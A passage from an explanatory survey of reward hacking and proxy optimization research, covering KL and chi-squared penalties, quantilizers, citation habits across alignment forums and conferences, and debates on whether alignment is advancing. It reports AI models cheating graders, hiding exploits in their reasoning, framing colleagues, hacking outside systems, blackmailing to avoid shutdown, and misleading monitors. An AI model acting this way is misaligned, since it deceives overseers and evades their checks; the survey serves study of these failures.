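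The formula for the optimal policy predicts roughly this. With β = 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the penalty does almost nothing to discourage cheating.

With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, one of the larger models still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without a penalty, its reasoning mentioned the exploit. This may be because a long passage of unusual reasoning adds more to the KL divergence than a short exploit does. If so, a weak penalty could make cheating harder for people to notice without making it less common.

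The broader misalignment was less consistent than in Anthropic's study. Among models that had learned of the exploits only from documents, the one from the highest-scoring run framed a colleague in 65 percent of the tests where it could, but misbehaved in at most 5.5 percent of cases on the other evaluations.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a benchmark. The incident drew attention to verifiable rewards because, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, many training tasks that use them seemed to be malformed or impossible and to teach models mainly to cheat. But the hack happened during a test, so it does not by itself show where the agents learned this behavior.

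Anthropic examined that question in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the study, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated readily, including in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. But on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless it was told in the prompt that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

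The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test. If Qi and colleagues' result holds for other models, much of the damage from bad training tasks may be limited to situations that resemble those tasks. But ordinary work can easily resemble them, because companies also use automatic tests to check agents' code.

OpenAI has described a related pattern it calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. During training, checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

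### Steering toward flatter rewards

The resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested seemed to work by leading the model to behaviour whose reward hardly varies with small changes. They also proposed a way to aim for such behaviour directly, called gradient regularization. If J is the average proxy reward and φ stands for the model's parameters, training maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

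The second term penalizes the squared slope of the reward. If the reward rises by 1 point as the parameters move a distance of 1, the squared slope is 1. If the same rise happens over a distance of 0.1, the squared slope is 100. A narrow peak in the reward is therefore harder for training to reach, because the settings around it are heavily penalized. To estimate the correction, the method computes the gradient before and after moving the parameters slightly along it. The difference shows how the slope is changing.

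The theory assumes that similar answers deserve similar true rewards, so a proxy that gives two very similar answers very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. The proxy is therefore inaccurate for a policy that produces many such pairs. The proof also requires continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, and language models have neither.

In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school math problems, with a larger language model that had the correct answers as the judge. True accuracy kept improving with regularization. Without it, the gradient grew sharply just as the model learned to fool the judge, and true accuracy collapsed. They also report that the method outperformed a KL penalty when training used learned reward models, and that it kept a model trained on rule-based math rewards from focusing on answer format. Their work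 adds an explanation and a confirmed prediction to earlier work on distance penalties. The method does not protect against an exploit whose reward is broad and flat, and they do not claim that it does.

### What a penalty can guarantee

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed what happens when a fixed check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, called exploits here. They found two reasons why exploits can make up a growing share of the passing answers. First, exploits that are already common contribute more to each update, which makes them more common still. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may increase the likelihood of exploits even more.

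Their simplest example has one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, with probabilities p_G, p_H and 1 − p. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

The more common of the two passing answers becomes even more common relative to the other. The table compares this result with the optimal policy under a weak KL penalty, which keeps the two answers in their original ratio.

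| Starting rates | No penalty, once 99% of answers pass | Weak KL penalty, at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% correct, 20% exploit | 6.5% correct, 92.5% exploit | 33% correct, 67% exploit |
| 20% correct, 10% exploit | 92.5% correct, 6.5% exploit | 67% correct, 33% exploit |

In the first row, training without a penalty raises the pass rate from 30 to 99 percent but makes correct answers rarer, so the penalty would have helped. In the second row, the penalty does harm because it preserves exploits that training would otherwise have almost eliminated. In both rows, training moves the policy further from the base policy than it needs to, which shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always find the closest passing policy.

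Developers cannot tell from what they observe in training which row they are in. If the correct answer and the exploit swapped roles, the check would return the same results and training would proceed identically. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method relying only on the check can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. This is essentially the mirror-world argument that Everitt and colleagues made in 2017, applied to the answers that pass. Moya and colleagues cite that paper and add an analysis of what follows for particular penalties.

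| Penalty on | What it limits | Why exploits can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from a reference | How far the policy moves | It does not control the direction of the move |
| Size of the reward's gradient | How sharply the reward changes with the parameters | If the check accepts everything, the gradient is zero however many answers are wrong |
| Changes in the ratio of two passing answers | Drift from the original ratio | The original ratio may favour the exploit |

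The KL penalty does limit how much training can change the probability of an exploit. If training starts at the reference with a pass rate of p₀ and follows the exact gradient, the divergence K never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, and the probability of an exploit changes by at most √(K/2). But with p₀ = 0.3, guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points requires β of at least 35. Even the optimal policy would then pass only 30.6 percent of the time, so the model would learn almost nothing. At the strengths Golechha and colleagues tried, the bound is above 100 percentage points, so it doesn't limit the change at all.

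Moya and colleagues propose adding information by having someone audit a sample of passing answers and label which are actually correct. Training then lowers the probability of the exploits found this way, leaving out any part of the correction that would slow the growth of the pass rate. The probability taken from exploits therefore goes to correct answers.

They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, 99.4 percent of answers to new prompts passed the check, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Training with audits of every passing answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 percent, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2 percent.

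The result with partial audits is more useful, because developers who can audit everything could reward correct answers directly. But the task was very easy to audit. Judging whether a large software change does what a user wanted takes much longer, and auditors may miss the same flaws that the tests miss.

### What the cheating rates show

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking for many current models across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Several models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 10 percent or more.

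Even the lowest rate adds up in ordinary use. An agent that met 50 such opportunities in a day and had a 0.8 percent chance of taking each one would cheat at least once on a third of days. At 4.1 percent, it would do so on 88 percent of days.

The spread shows that current methods can produce models that rarely cheat on these scenarios, but not which method is responsible. The grouping is weak evidence about the KL penalty, because this second group includes models from Nvidia, SpaceXAI and Google as well as from Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5. The companies also differ in their training tasks, safety training and base models, and outsiders don't know the details of some recipes, such as Anthropic's. Isolating the penalty's effect would require training the same model with and without it.

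Gray Swan says that models often learn reward hacking in training, when they discover they can pass a check without doing the task. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also suspect training techniques. CyberScoop reports that the researchers found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat. Both statements are about training in general, not the missing KL penalty specifically. The rates might also overstate how often some models cheat in everyday use if, like the model Qi and colleagues trained, they cheat mainly when they expect to be graded.

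### Forgotten, or judged not to apply?

Developers who dropped the KL penalty knew why it had been used. Lambert teaches its history in the same lecture that explains its removal, and Ivison and colleagues tried it before deciding against it. The GLM-5 report warns that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, and describes combining them with rules and other kinds of judges. Dropping the penalty was also partly an application of earlier research. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the decision in part to Gao and colleagues, who found in 2022 that a KL penalty slowed training without improving the true objective at a given divergence.

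The developers had less support for assuming that the checks were good enough to optimize without the KL penalty. Their main reasons for dropping it were faster learning and higher reward, but a weak check also rewards answers that exploit it. Lambert reports that a small penalty lowered reward in the terminal experiments, which could mean that the model solved fewer tasks, took fewer shortcuts, or both.

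Restoring a small KL penalty would probably not have prevented the cheating, since the open models that Golechha and colleagues trained mostly learned to cheat even with one. There is better evidence for repairing the tasks, which developers have begun to treat as a safety measure. In its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

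## Alignment forums and machine-learning venues

Researchers publish work on proxy optimization in two sets of venues. The first is the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum. The second is machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, along with the preprints that researchers usually post online before or during review. Kosoy and Gillen published their work on quantilizers on the forums, while most work on chi-squared penalties appeared in conference papers and preprints.

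### Posts and papers

A LessWrong user can publish an idea the same day they write it up. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote on posts and argue with the author in public comments. Posts don't have to include an experiment or a survey of earlier work.

A conference paper takes much longer. Authors submit it by a fixed deadline and usually wait months for a decision. Several anonymous reviewers judge whether it is new, correct and well supported, and they expect experiments, comparisons with existing methods and a section on related work. Accepted papers and citations help researchers get jobs and grants, which gives authors a reason to present their work as new and successful.

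Authors can share a conjecture or doubt on a forum soon after it occurs to them, but they may never test it, and researchers elsewhere may never see it. Conference papers are easier to find and cite, but they leave less room for unfinished ideas and partly successful results.

Carey wrote about quantilizers for both audiences in 2019, in a workshop paper and a forum post. The paper's abstract made the method sound successful, but in the post Carey left open whether it suited any important task.

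### How Catastrophic Goodhart changed

Work on heavy-tailed errors appeared both on alignment forums and in machine-learning venues. It began in 2023 with forum posts that modelled optimization as a random choice among outputs scoring above a threshold, and assumed that the error and the true value were independent. In a 2024 post, the authors replaced the threshold with a KL penalty, which is closer to what developers do, and proved without assuming independence that optimization could fail. They considered that assumption the weakest part of the earlier work.

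Kwa and colleagues presented the work at an ICML 2024 workshop, and the abstract they submitted already reported measurements of real reward models. They then presented a poster at NeurIPS on 11 December 2024, with an abstract that differed by only a few words.

| | 2024 forum post | NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Four, all about KL divergence | Six, including two about thresholds |
| Evidence on reward models | A brief note that two models' highest scores were below 100 | Score distributions for two models and a search for high-scoring inputs |
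| Condition for the positive theorem | Light tails and independence | The same, plus a true value with no upper limit |
| Quantilizers | Suggested as an alternative | Not mentioned |
| Examples of heavy tails | Robot sensor errors, wealth, financial returns, exploits in physics simulators | Mainly financial returns |

Some of these changes were clear improvements. The extra condition corrects a mistake, because the average true value can't grow without limit if the true value has a maximum. The paper also includes evidence about reward models, which the forum post had deferred to a later post.

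In the published version, Kwa and colleagues drop the independence assumption only from the three theorems about KL divergence and its failure. They still need it for the positive theorem and for both theorems about thresholds.

The paper also omits some useful material from the forum post. In the post, the authors credited Taylor with quantilizers and wrote that capping the density ratio would still give positive true value when errors are heavy-tailed. In the paper, they wrote only that other kinds of regularization might work. They may have removed the claim because they had not proved it, but someone who reads only the paper will not learn that a remedy with a guarantee against hidden harm already existed.

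They also dropped a practical warning that a policy exploiting a heavy-tailed error can match the base policy almost all the time, so people who watch its ordinary behaviour may not notice anything wrong.

Peer reviewers missed at least two errors in the paper. The printed proof of the positive theorem is circular because its last step assumes that the average true value becomes infinite, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. The conclusion still holds under a slightly stronger condition on the tails. The paper's counterexample about errors that average zero also gives the wrong limit.

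The same people took this result to both alignment forums and machine-learning venues. MATS, a 12-week program in Berkeley that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, lists the paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso as the work of two of its fellows. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks, supported the paper. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso knew about quantilizers and left them out when they wrote for a different audience, so the missing reference to Taylor did not result from a lack of contact between the two communities.

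### A small citation audit

The reference lists of six papers give a rough idea of which connections to earlier work appear in published papers. The table records whether each paper cites Taylor's work on quantilizers and whether it cites the finance research on limiting divergence from a reference model.

| Paper | Cites Taylor | Cites the finance research |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | No |
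| Kwa and colleagues, 2024 | No | No |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, *Correlated Proxies* | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | No | No |
| Bakshi and Bose, 2026 | No | No |

Half of the papers cite Taylor, and none cites the finance research. Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as closely related to their subject and cite Taylor, Carey, and Everitt and colleagues. Huang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced the chi-squared penalty for human comparisons, instead place their work in a growing body of reinforcement-learning theory on the benefits of chi-squared divergence, and name three other papers from 2024.

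Forum posts are rarer in these lists than Taylor's paper. Gao and colleagues cite one, an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how ordinary training methods might lead to an AI takeover. They cite it for the general danger of misalignment, not for a technical result. Cohen and colleagues, Bakshi and Bose, and Kwa and colleagues cite none, even though Kwa and colleagues have written posts themselves.

The form of publication partly explains which ideas get cited. Taylor's idea began in the alignment community, but it appeared in a 2016 workshop paper that other researchers could cite in the usual way. Kosoy's method for planning many steps ahead with a quantilizer and Gillen's use of generalization bounds exist only as forum posts. The papers by Gao, Kwa, Cohen and Bakshi and their co-authors cite neither.

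Machine-learning authors do sometimes cite informal writing, however. Gao and colleagues cite a Google document, a personal blog and Cotra's essay. They may have missed some forum work or found it less relevant.

The audit covers only six papers, which are important to the history of proxy optimization but are not a random sample of the field. Three of them share a chi-squared bound, so they may also have similar citation patterns. The audit also does not measure how often forum authors cite conference papers or finance journals.

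Citations also don't show everything that researchers knew. Kwa and colleagues had discussed quantilizers on the forum, but counting citations would make them look less informed about the subject than Gao and colleagues.

The complete absence of finance research is harder to explain by publication format. Kruse and colleagues wrote formal papers with theorems and references, as did Glasserman and Xu. Different vocabulary is a more likely obstacle. Three literatures use different terms for the same mathematical objects:

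| Meaning | Quantilizer research | Offline reinforcement learning | Risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where optimization starts | Base distribution | Reference policy | Reference model |
| What the optimizer raises | Utility | Reward | Loss |
| Limit on the density ratio | 1/q | L∞-concentrability | Risk envelope |

A search for "reward hacking" or "overoptimization" is unlikely to find a paper about worst-case losses. A researcher who found one might still not immediately see that it contained the same calculation, because risk managers use that calculation for a different purpose.

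### What larger studies measure

Studies of thousands of papers measure how divided AI research is, though they draw the boundaries in different places. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within either AI safety or AI ethics.

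This percentage should be compared with a baseline, because people in a large group will mostly work with one another even if they choose partners at random. Random pairing would put 50 percent of collaborations within a group if the two groups were equally large, and 82 percent if one were nine times as large as the other. Roytburg and Miller found better evidence of a divide in the whole network of co-authors, where researchers in the two communities were farther apart and harder to reach through chains of collaboration.

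But the study measured the divide between safety and ethics researchers, and both groups publish at conferences. Its data exclude forum posts and finance journals. A researcher who writes on the Alignment Forum and at NeurIPS would count simply as a safety researcher. The study makes it more plausible that neighbouring communities miss each other's work, but it can't show how often a forum result goes unnoticed at a conference.

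A narrower survey, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), shows how much alignment work now appears in conventional venues. Annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and judged that 497 focused on alignment. The survey then analysed 281 of these that dealt with text and the social side of alignment.

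For each paper, the annotators first wrote a free-form label for what the model should be aligned with, and ended up with 25 different labels. They also needed a label for abstracts that did not clearly state a target. Because "alignment" covers so many aims, a search for the word returns a lot of material unrelated to proxy optimization. Moving forum posts into the same archives would therefore make them easier to cite, but not necessarily easier to find.

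### Should forum work become preprints?

One proposal is for forum authors to write up their results and post them on arXiv, the server that most machine-learning researchers use for preprints. This would be faster than submitting to a conference because preprints do not require peer review.

The history of Goodhart's law offers some support. Garrabrant published the list of four Goodhart types on LessWrong, then expanded it with Manheim into a 2018 preprint. Gao and colleagues used those categories to interpret their curves in 2022. Four years later, Bakshi and Bose used them to explain why a robot arm reached for places its reward model overrated. Both papers cite the preprint, so an idea from a forum reached language-model research and robotics.

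Writing a preprint also forces authors to define their terms in one place. The heavy-tail result was spread over several posts, with the full proofs in separate appendices and the experiments promised for later. A newcomer had to read through them to learn which assumptions still applied. The paper brought together the threshold model, the KL penalty and the measurements.

The main argument against the proposal is that papers take longer to write. Suppose a post takes three working days and a careful paper takes thirty. A researcher could then post about ten ideas in the time needed to write a paper on one. If nine of the ten turn out to be wrong or uninteresting, the researcher can find out sooner from comments on the posts. Requiring a paper for each would slow the search without improving the one idea that mattered.

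Informal posts also suit material that has no natural place in a paper. The 2024 post on heavy tails, for example, explains why the failure it describes differs from a treacherous turn, in which an AI deliberately behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Forum readers might easily have confused the two, because both involve rare and extreme actions. Conference reviewers would probably have considered the comparison a distraction.

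These arguments apply at different stages. A new idea benefits from being shared quickly and criticized, but once other people start using a result, it benefits from a stable version with complete proofs. Kosoy's method is a good candidate for a paper because it answers a known objection to quantilizers and outsiders would have trouble finding it. A post that lists open questions is probably better left as a post.

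Authors can also use both systems for the same work. Cohen and colleagues published their imitation research as a formal paper, and forum readers then debated the method's purpose on a separate page. Someone who read the paper outside the forum would see only the authors' discussion of its limits.

The finance results, however, were already in formal papers, so more preprints would not have helped anyone find them. Someone would have had to notice that two fields were using the same mathematics.

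### What AI research agents change

AI agents can read far more than a person and do not have to stay within one field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents develop and test remedies for alignment problems. Four "librarian" agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first survey earlier work, so that the agents proposing methods build on it instead of reinventing it.

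The librarians work in parallel. The first covers general methods for making trained models safer, the second covers methods for the particular failure, the third looks for its causes and the pitfalls in measuring it, and the fourth covers recent work on related topics. For each method, a librarian records the main idea, when it should help, the quantity that training optimizes, and a recipe with the settings needed to reproduce it. Librarians check the shared survey before adding to it, and the research agents can read and extend it throughout the project.

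This could prevent many ordinary repetitions. An agent that proposed averaging several reward models would quickly find that others had tried it and that the models' shared mistakes remained. It might not find the finance results, because all four assignments start from AI safety and the target failure. None involves checking whether another field has solved the same equation under a different name.

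Bakshi and Bose used Claude for their literature search, which makes their paper a small test of AI-assisted searching. Their 44 references range from Smith and Winkler's work on business decisions to a 2021 robotics paper, the source of their chi-squared weighting rule. The robotics paper appeared three years before Huang and colleagues proposed a chi-squared penalty for language models, so the search found a relevant precedent in another field.

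But the list includes neither Taylor nor the finance research. It does include *Correlated Proxies*, but Bakshi and Bose did not mention the matching formula there. Noticing the match required comparing the theorems as well as finding the paper. This is only one case, and the authors directed and reviewed the search, so it is impossible to say how much of the omission was due to Claude.

Agents can also make it easier to repeat known ideas. There are infinitely many ways to measure the distance between two policies, and an agent could turn any of them into a training method, run a standard experiment and write a paper. Suppose 30 of every 100 papers repeat a known idea. If agents increase the number of papers from 100 to 1,000 and the proportion stays the same, 300 will be repeats. A search that catches 90 percent of these will still miss 30, as many as before. Reviewers will also have ten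 times as many papers to check.

An agent could use a librarian's notes on what each method optimizes to make a more direct check. It could calculate a proposed penalty for a few example policies and compare the results with those of known penalties. The coverage coefficient, for example, is always exactly 1 higher than the chi-squared divergence. From a few such matches, a researcher would know which older paper to read before claiming a new result, though the matches would not prove that the two measures are equivalent.

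## The arguments that the field is stalled and that it is advancing

People who disagree about whether this field has stalled are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether theory accumulates, whether the companies that train AI systems use it, or whether either is improving fast enough for the systems those companies will build next. For example, someone can believe that theory is accumulating steadily and still expect it to come too late for those systems.

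### Does the theory accumulate?

One argument for stagnation is that each guarantee requires something designers rarely have, such as a trusted base policy or a limit on the proxy's error. On this view, researchers have spent a decade shifting the difficulty from one assumption to another without reducing it.

| Remedy | What its guarantee needs | How developers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing or best-of-n | Little hidden harm under the base policy, and no hidden benefits | Review a sample of the base policy's actions |
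| KL penalty | Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value | Estimate the tails; nobody has a good test of independence |
| Chi-squared penalty | A limit on the spread of errors under the base policy | Compare the proxy with careful ratings on a sample |
| Several reward models | Disagreement wherever the models are wrong | Compare them with a judge that doesn't share their mistakes |
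| Automatic checks | Few wrong answers that pass | Audit a sample of passing answers |

The complaint describes the guarantees accurately, but any guarantee will always need some assumption. Everitt and colleagues showed with their mirror-world argument that no remedy can work regardless of the proxy's errors, so the lack of one does not mean the field is stalled. A fairer question is whether the assumptions have become easier to meet.

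Some fixes have moved the difficulty to a place where people can deal with it, at least when the stakes are moderate. Suppose a company wants an agent's chance of causing a disaster to be at most one in a thousand per decision. If the agent maximizes its proxy, no amount of evidence about the base policy is enough, because the agent may do something the base policy never does. If the agent is a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the company only has to show that the base policy causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions. Reviewers who check n actions and find no disaster can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n, so they need about 30,000 clean reviews, which is expensive but possible. If the stakes are so extreme that the agent's risk must be at most one in a million, they would need 30 million clean reviews and would have to recognize every disaster they saw, which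 is probably impractical.

This is also the best argument that knowing which assumption each guarantee needs is an advance. Much of public-key cryptography rests on proofs that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some well-studied mathematical problem. These proofs also move a difficulty without removing it, but they show people where to look for weaknesses. Similarly, developers had little reason to measure the tails of a reward model's scores until Kwa and colleagues proved that they matter. But mathematicians have spent decades attacking the problems behind encryption, while hardly anyone has tested whether a reward model's errors are independent of true value.

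Some commenters on alignment forums consider quantilization a dead end because even a perfect limit on optimization would miss what they see as the real danger, that even a modest goal can conflict with what people want. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still expect people to shut it down. The surest way to get its paperclips might then be to remove people's ability to interfere.

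The weak step in the objection is "the surest way", because an agent that searches every possible plan for the one most likely to succeed is still optimizing without limit, but for certainty instead of paperclips. A quantilizer would choose to disable its overseers at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does. The objection therefore counts more against agents with modest goals and unlimited search than against agents that stay near trusted behaviour. It still has some force against quantilizers, since people often harm others and a quantilizer can amplify that. One researcher working on agents with limited goals replied that most such conflicts start with the task a person assigns, so the system should refuse tasks that interfere with other people's goals. They also doubted that random choice is enough, since unsafe plans may not be rare, and preferred to select plans by explicit safety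 criteria.

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (LessWrong, December 2024) makes the broader charge that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems. Wentworth compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. He attributes this partly to selection. For example, one newcomer takes on a central problem, correctly concludes after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work, while another picks an easier problem, produces some modest results and keeps getting funded.

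This mechanism can have a large effect. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave each year, then after three years about 6 are still working on hard problems and 36 on easier ones, even though nobody decided that the easier problems mattered more.

But Wentworth concedes that the numbers would be the same if the easier problems were the better choice. He assumes that most work is misdirected and refers readers elsewhere for the argument, so the post explains a pattern without showing that the pattern is bad. One LessWrong reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticizes is people sensibly prioritizing problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also cited a comment by Leo Gao, who led the 2022 measurements of overoptimization, that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work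 anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer still objected to treating alignment as one big problem to solve, because trying to understand AI systems scientifically can also be valuable.

Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. Researchers glimpse a hard problem, see no way to start, turn to something easier and then rationalize the choice. One such rationalization is to add a simplifying assumption and insist that the problem is impossible without it. The theory of proxy optimization sounds a lot like this, except that its impossibility claim is a theorem. But the theorem shows only that researchers need some assumption, which doesn't justify assuming independent errors just to make the proof easier.

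The record on proxy optimization fits Wentworth's account only in part. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, came out of MATS, one of the programs that Wentworth's imaginary newcomers might join. In Wentworth's story, someone who discovers why a problem is hard ends up with nothing to show for it, but Kwa and colleagues made the difficulty into a result. The series of papers on chi-squared penalties fits the account better, because analysing another distance measure is much easier than finding a trustworthy base policy for tasks that people can't judge.

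### Does practice use the theory?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* could be excellent theory without affecting how companies train models. *What just happened?*, a forum post by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that theory and practice separated early. Around 2018, researchers including Paul Christiano had several proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for one person to judge. Christiano proposed combining many systems that imitate people, reasoning that if imitation is safe, the combination might be too. According to the post, the engineering work that followed had little to do with these arguments. The team added RLHF because it improved performance, and OpenAI's raters later preferred answers from a model trained with it to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. A company that cared only about capabilities would also have wanted RLHF for that improvement.

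The charge fits those ambitious proposals better than it fits the KL penalty. Ziegler, Christiano and colleagues used that penalty partly to guard against reward-model errors, and later developers dropped it partly because of measurements by Gao and colleagues. So research on proxy optimization affected practice, but neither decision depended on a theorem.

The most detailed optimistic case from inside a company also makes little use of theory. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) argues that developers can improve safeguards from one model to the next. Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, became nervous in early 2025, when the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning showed worrying behaviour, including a Claude model that tended to cheat on coding tests. He wrote an internal memo about the danger, but now thinks the memo has not aged well.

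Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One language model is given a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to elicit misbehavior from the model being tested. Another language model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. The interventions were often simple. For example, Anthropic added some example data, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic reward-model data to stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, and the measured rate of such behavior fell to almost zero.

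The audit score is itself a proxy, so a model could raise it by behaving well only in situations that look like audits. To check for this, Leike's team removed a dataset that they found had made Opus 4.5 more aware of evaluations, and the resulting model was both less aware of them and less misaligned. This is good evidence about one model, but Leike says he can't vouch for other companies' models. The record since January is mixed. Anthropic's September warning about reward hacking would be unexpected if models were steadily improving, but some of the newest models had the lowest cheating rates that TechRadar reported in December.

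Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further than Leike. He co-wrote the proof that a KL penalty can fail, but in December 2025 he quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He gives his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, though he says there that he is not fully convinced. The classic worry was that optimizing a proxy would make AI systems value things people don't. Companies have since applied more and more reinforcement learning, and in his view the models have mostly become better at following their developers' intentions. He had expected far more reward hacking than he has seen. Models also tend to report it when asked, so he suspects that companies already have models monitor themselves.

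These views are compatible with his theorem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concluded that the KL penalty alone could not explain why RLHF had worked. The post suggests another explanation, that models learn what people consider good and bad from the text they are first trained on, and later training only has to draw it out. In proxy optimization terms, developers got a much better base policy than anyone had expected. If so, the guarantees help explain why RLHF worked. They also give a reason for caution, because the protection a good base policy provides weakens as training moves further away from it.

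In one of his examples, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) rewarded a model using a proxy for honesty, a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. Garriga-Alonso reports that lies fell from 25 to 5 percent and that the model never learned to fool the detector, even though nobody updated the detector during training. But Cundy and Gleave also found that models could learn to evade detection if the KL penalty was weaker or the detector less accurate. The method seems to have worked partly because the model stayed near the base policy.

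Garriga-Alonso thinks the biggest objection is that models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide such plans in their written reasoning, and nobody has found any there. That answer was reasonable at the time but may already be out of date. A year later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given their monitors a cover story. In his MATS profile, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, Garriga-Alonso limits his claim to models in the current paradigm and says researchers should try to foresee the problems of later ones.

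### Is either moving fast enough?

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, accepts much of the optimists' evidence in his November 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considers most current models fairly well aligned. He would expect developers to succeed if the only remaining work were to train away faults that people can easily detect, including reward hacking.

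He worries about what happens when people can no longer detect the faults. As long as a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers have some access to the true objective and can correct the proxy. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are exploits, and developers replace every exploit their reviewers find with an honest answer. If the reviewers recognize 95 percent of the exploits, 0.5 percent of answers will still be exploits. If they recognize only 20 percent, 8 percent of answers will still be exploits. In both cases, the reviewers would report that no exploits remain.

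Hubinger is most concerned about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gaining money and influence helps a model succeed. In early 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20 to 25 percent. Companies had done little of it when he wrote the post, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence of how models trained this way would behave. Among other things, he wants better predictions of how training generalizes, and training methods that developers can trust even when they can't evaluate the result. Theorems about proxies would be most useful for these purposes, because developers couldn't rely on checking the answers.

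Leike agrees that this part is unsolved, and describes current work as alignment "on easy mode". He plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the harder problem. People could still check its work, since it would work at their level in their own field. But Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear right answers, and alignment research is one of those tasks.

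A reader of Leike's post also objected that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas automated researchers built from one model may all make the same ones. Three independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 10 percent of the time will all miss it once in a thousand cases, but three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it 10 percent of the time. Ensembles of reward models had the same problem. Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting findings many times, but replication removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

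Garriga-Alonso is confident about later models because he thinks developers can fail repeatedly and learn from it, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. He argues that progress has been smooth, so no single new model will suddenly be powerful enough to make a failure final. That is plausible as long as people notice the failures. But a model that helps design its successor could pass on its flaws without being powerful itself, and its developers might not find out until several generations later.

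People also disagree about whether the step from each model to the next is growing. If successive models can complete tasks that take a person 4, 8 and 16 hours, each step adds more hours than the last, but each is one doubling. Neither hours nor doublings directly measure how much harder the next model will be to supervise.

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress. By September, statements from people at AI companies were more pessimistic. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, as Singh reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* OpenAI's chief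 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote at about the same time that no lab had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

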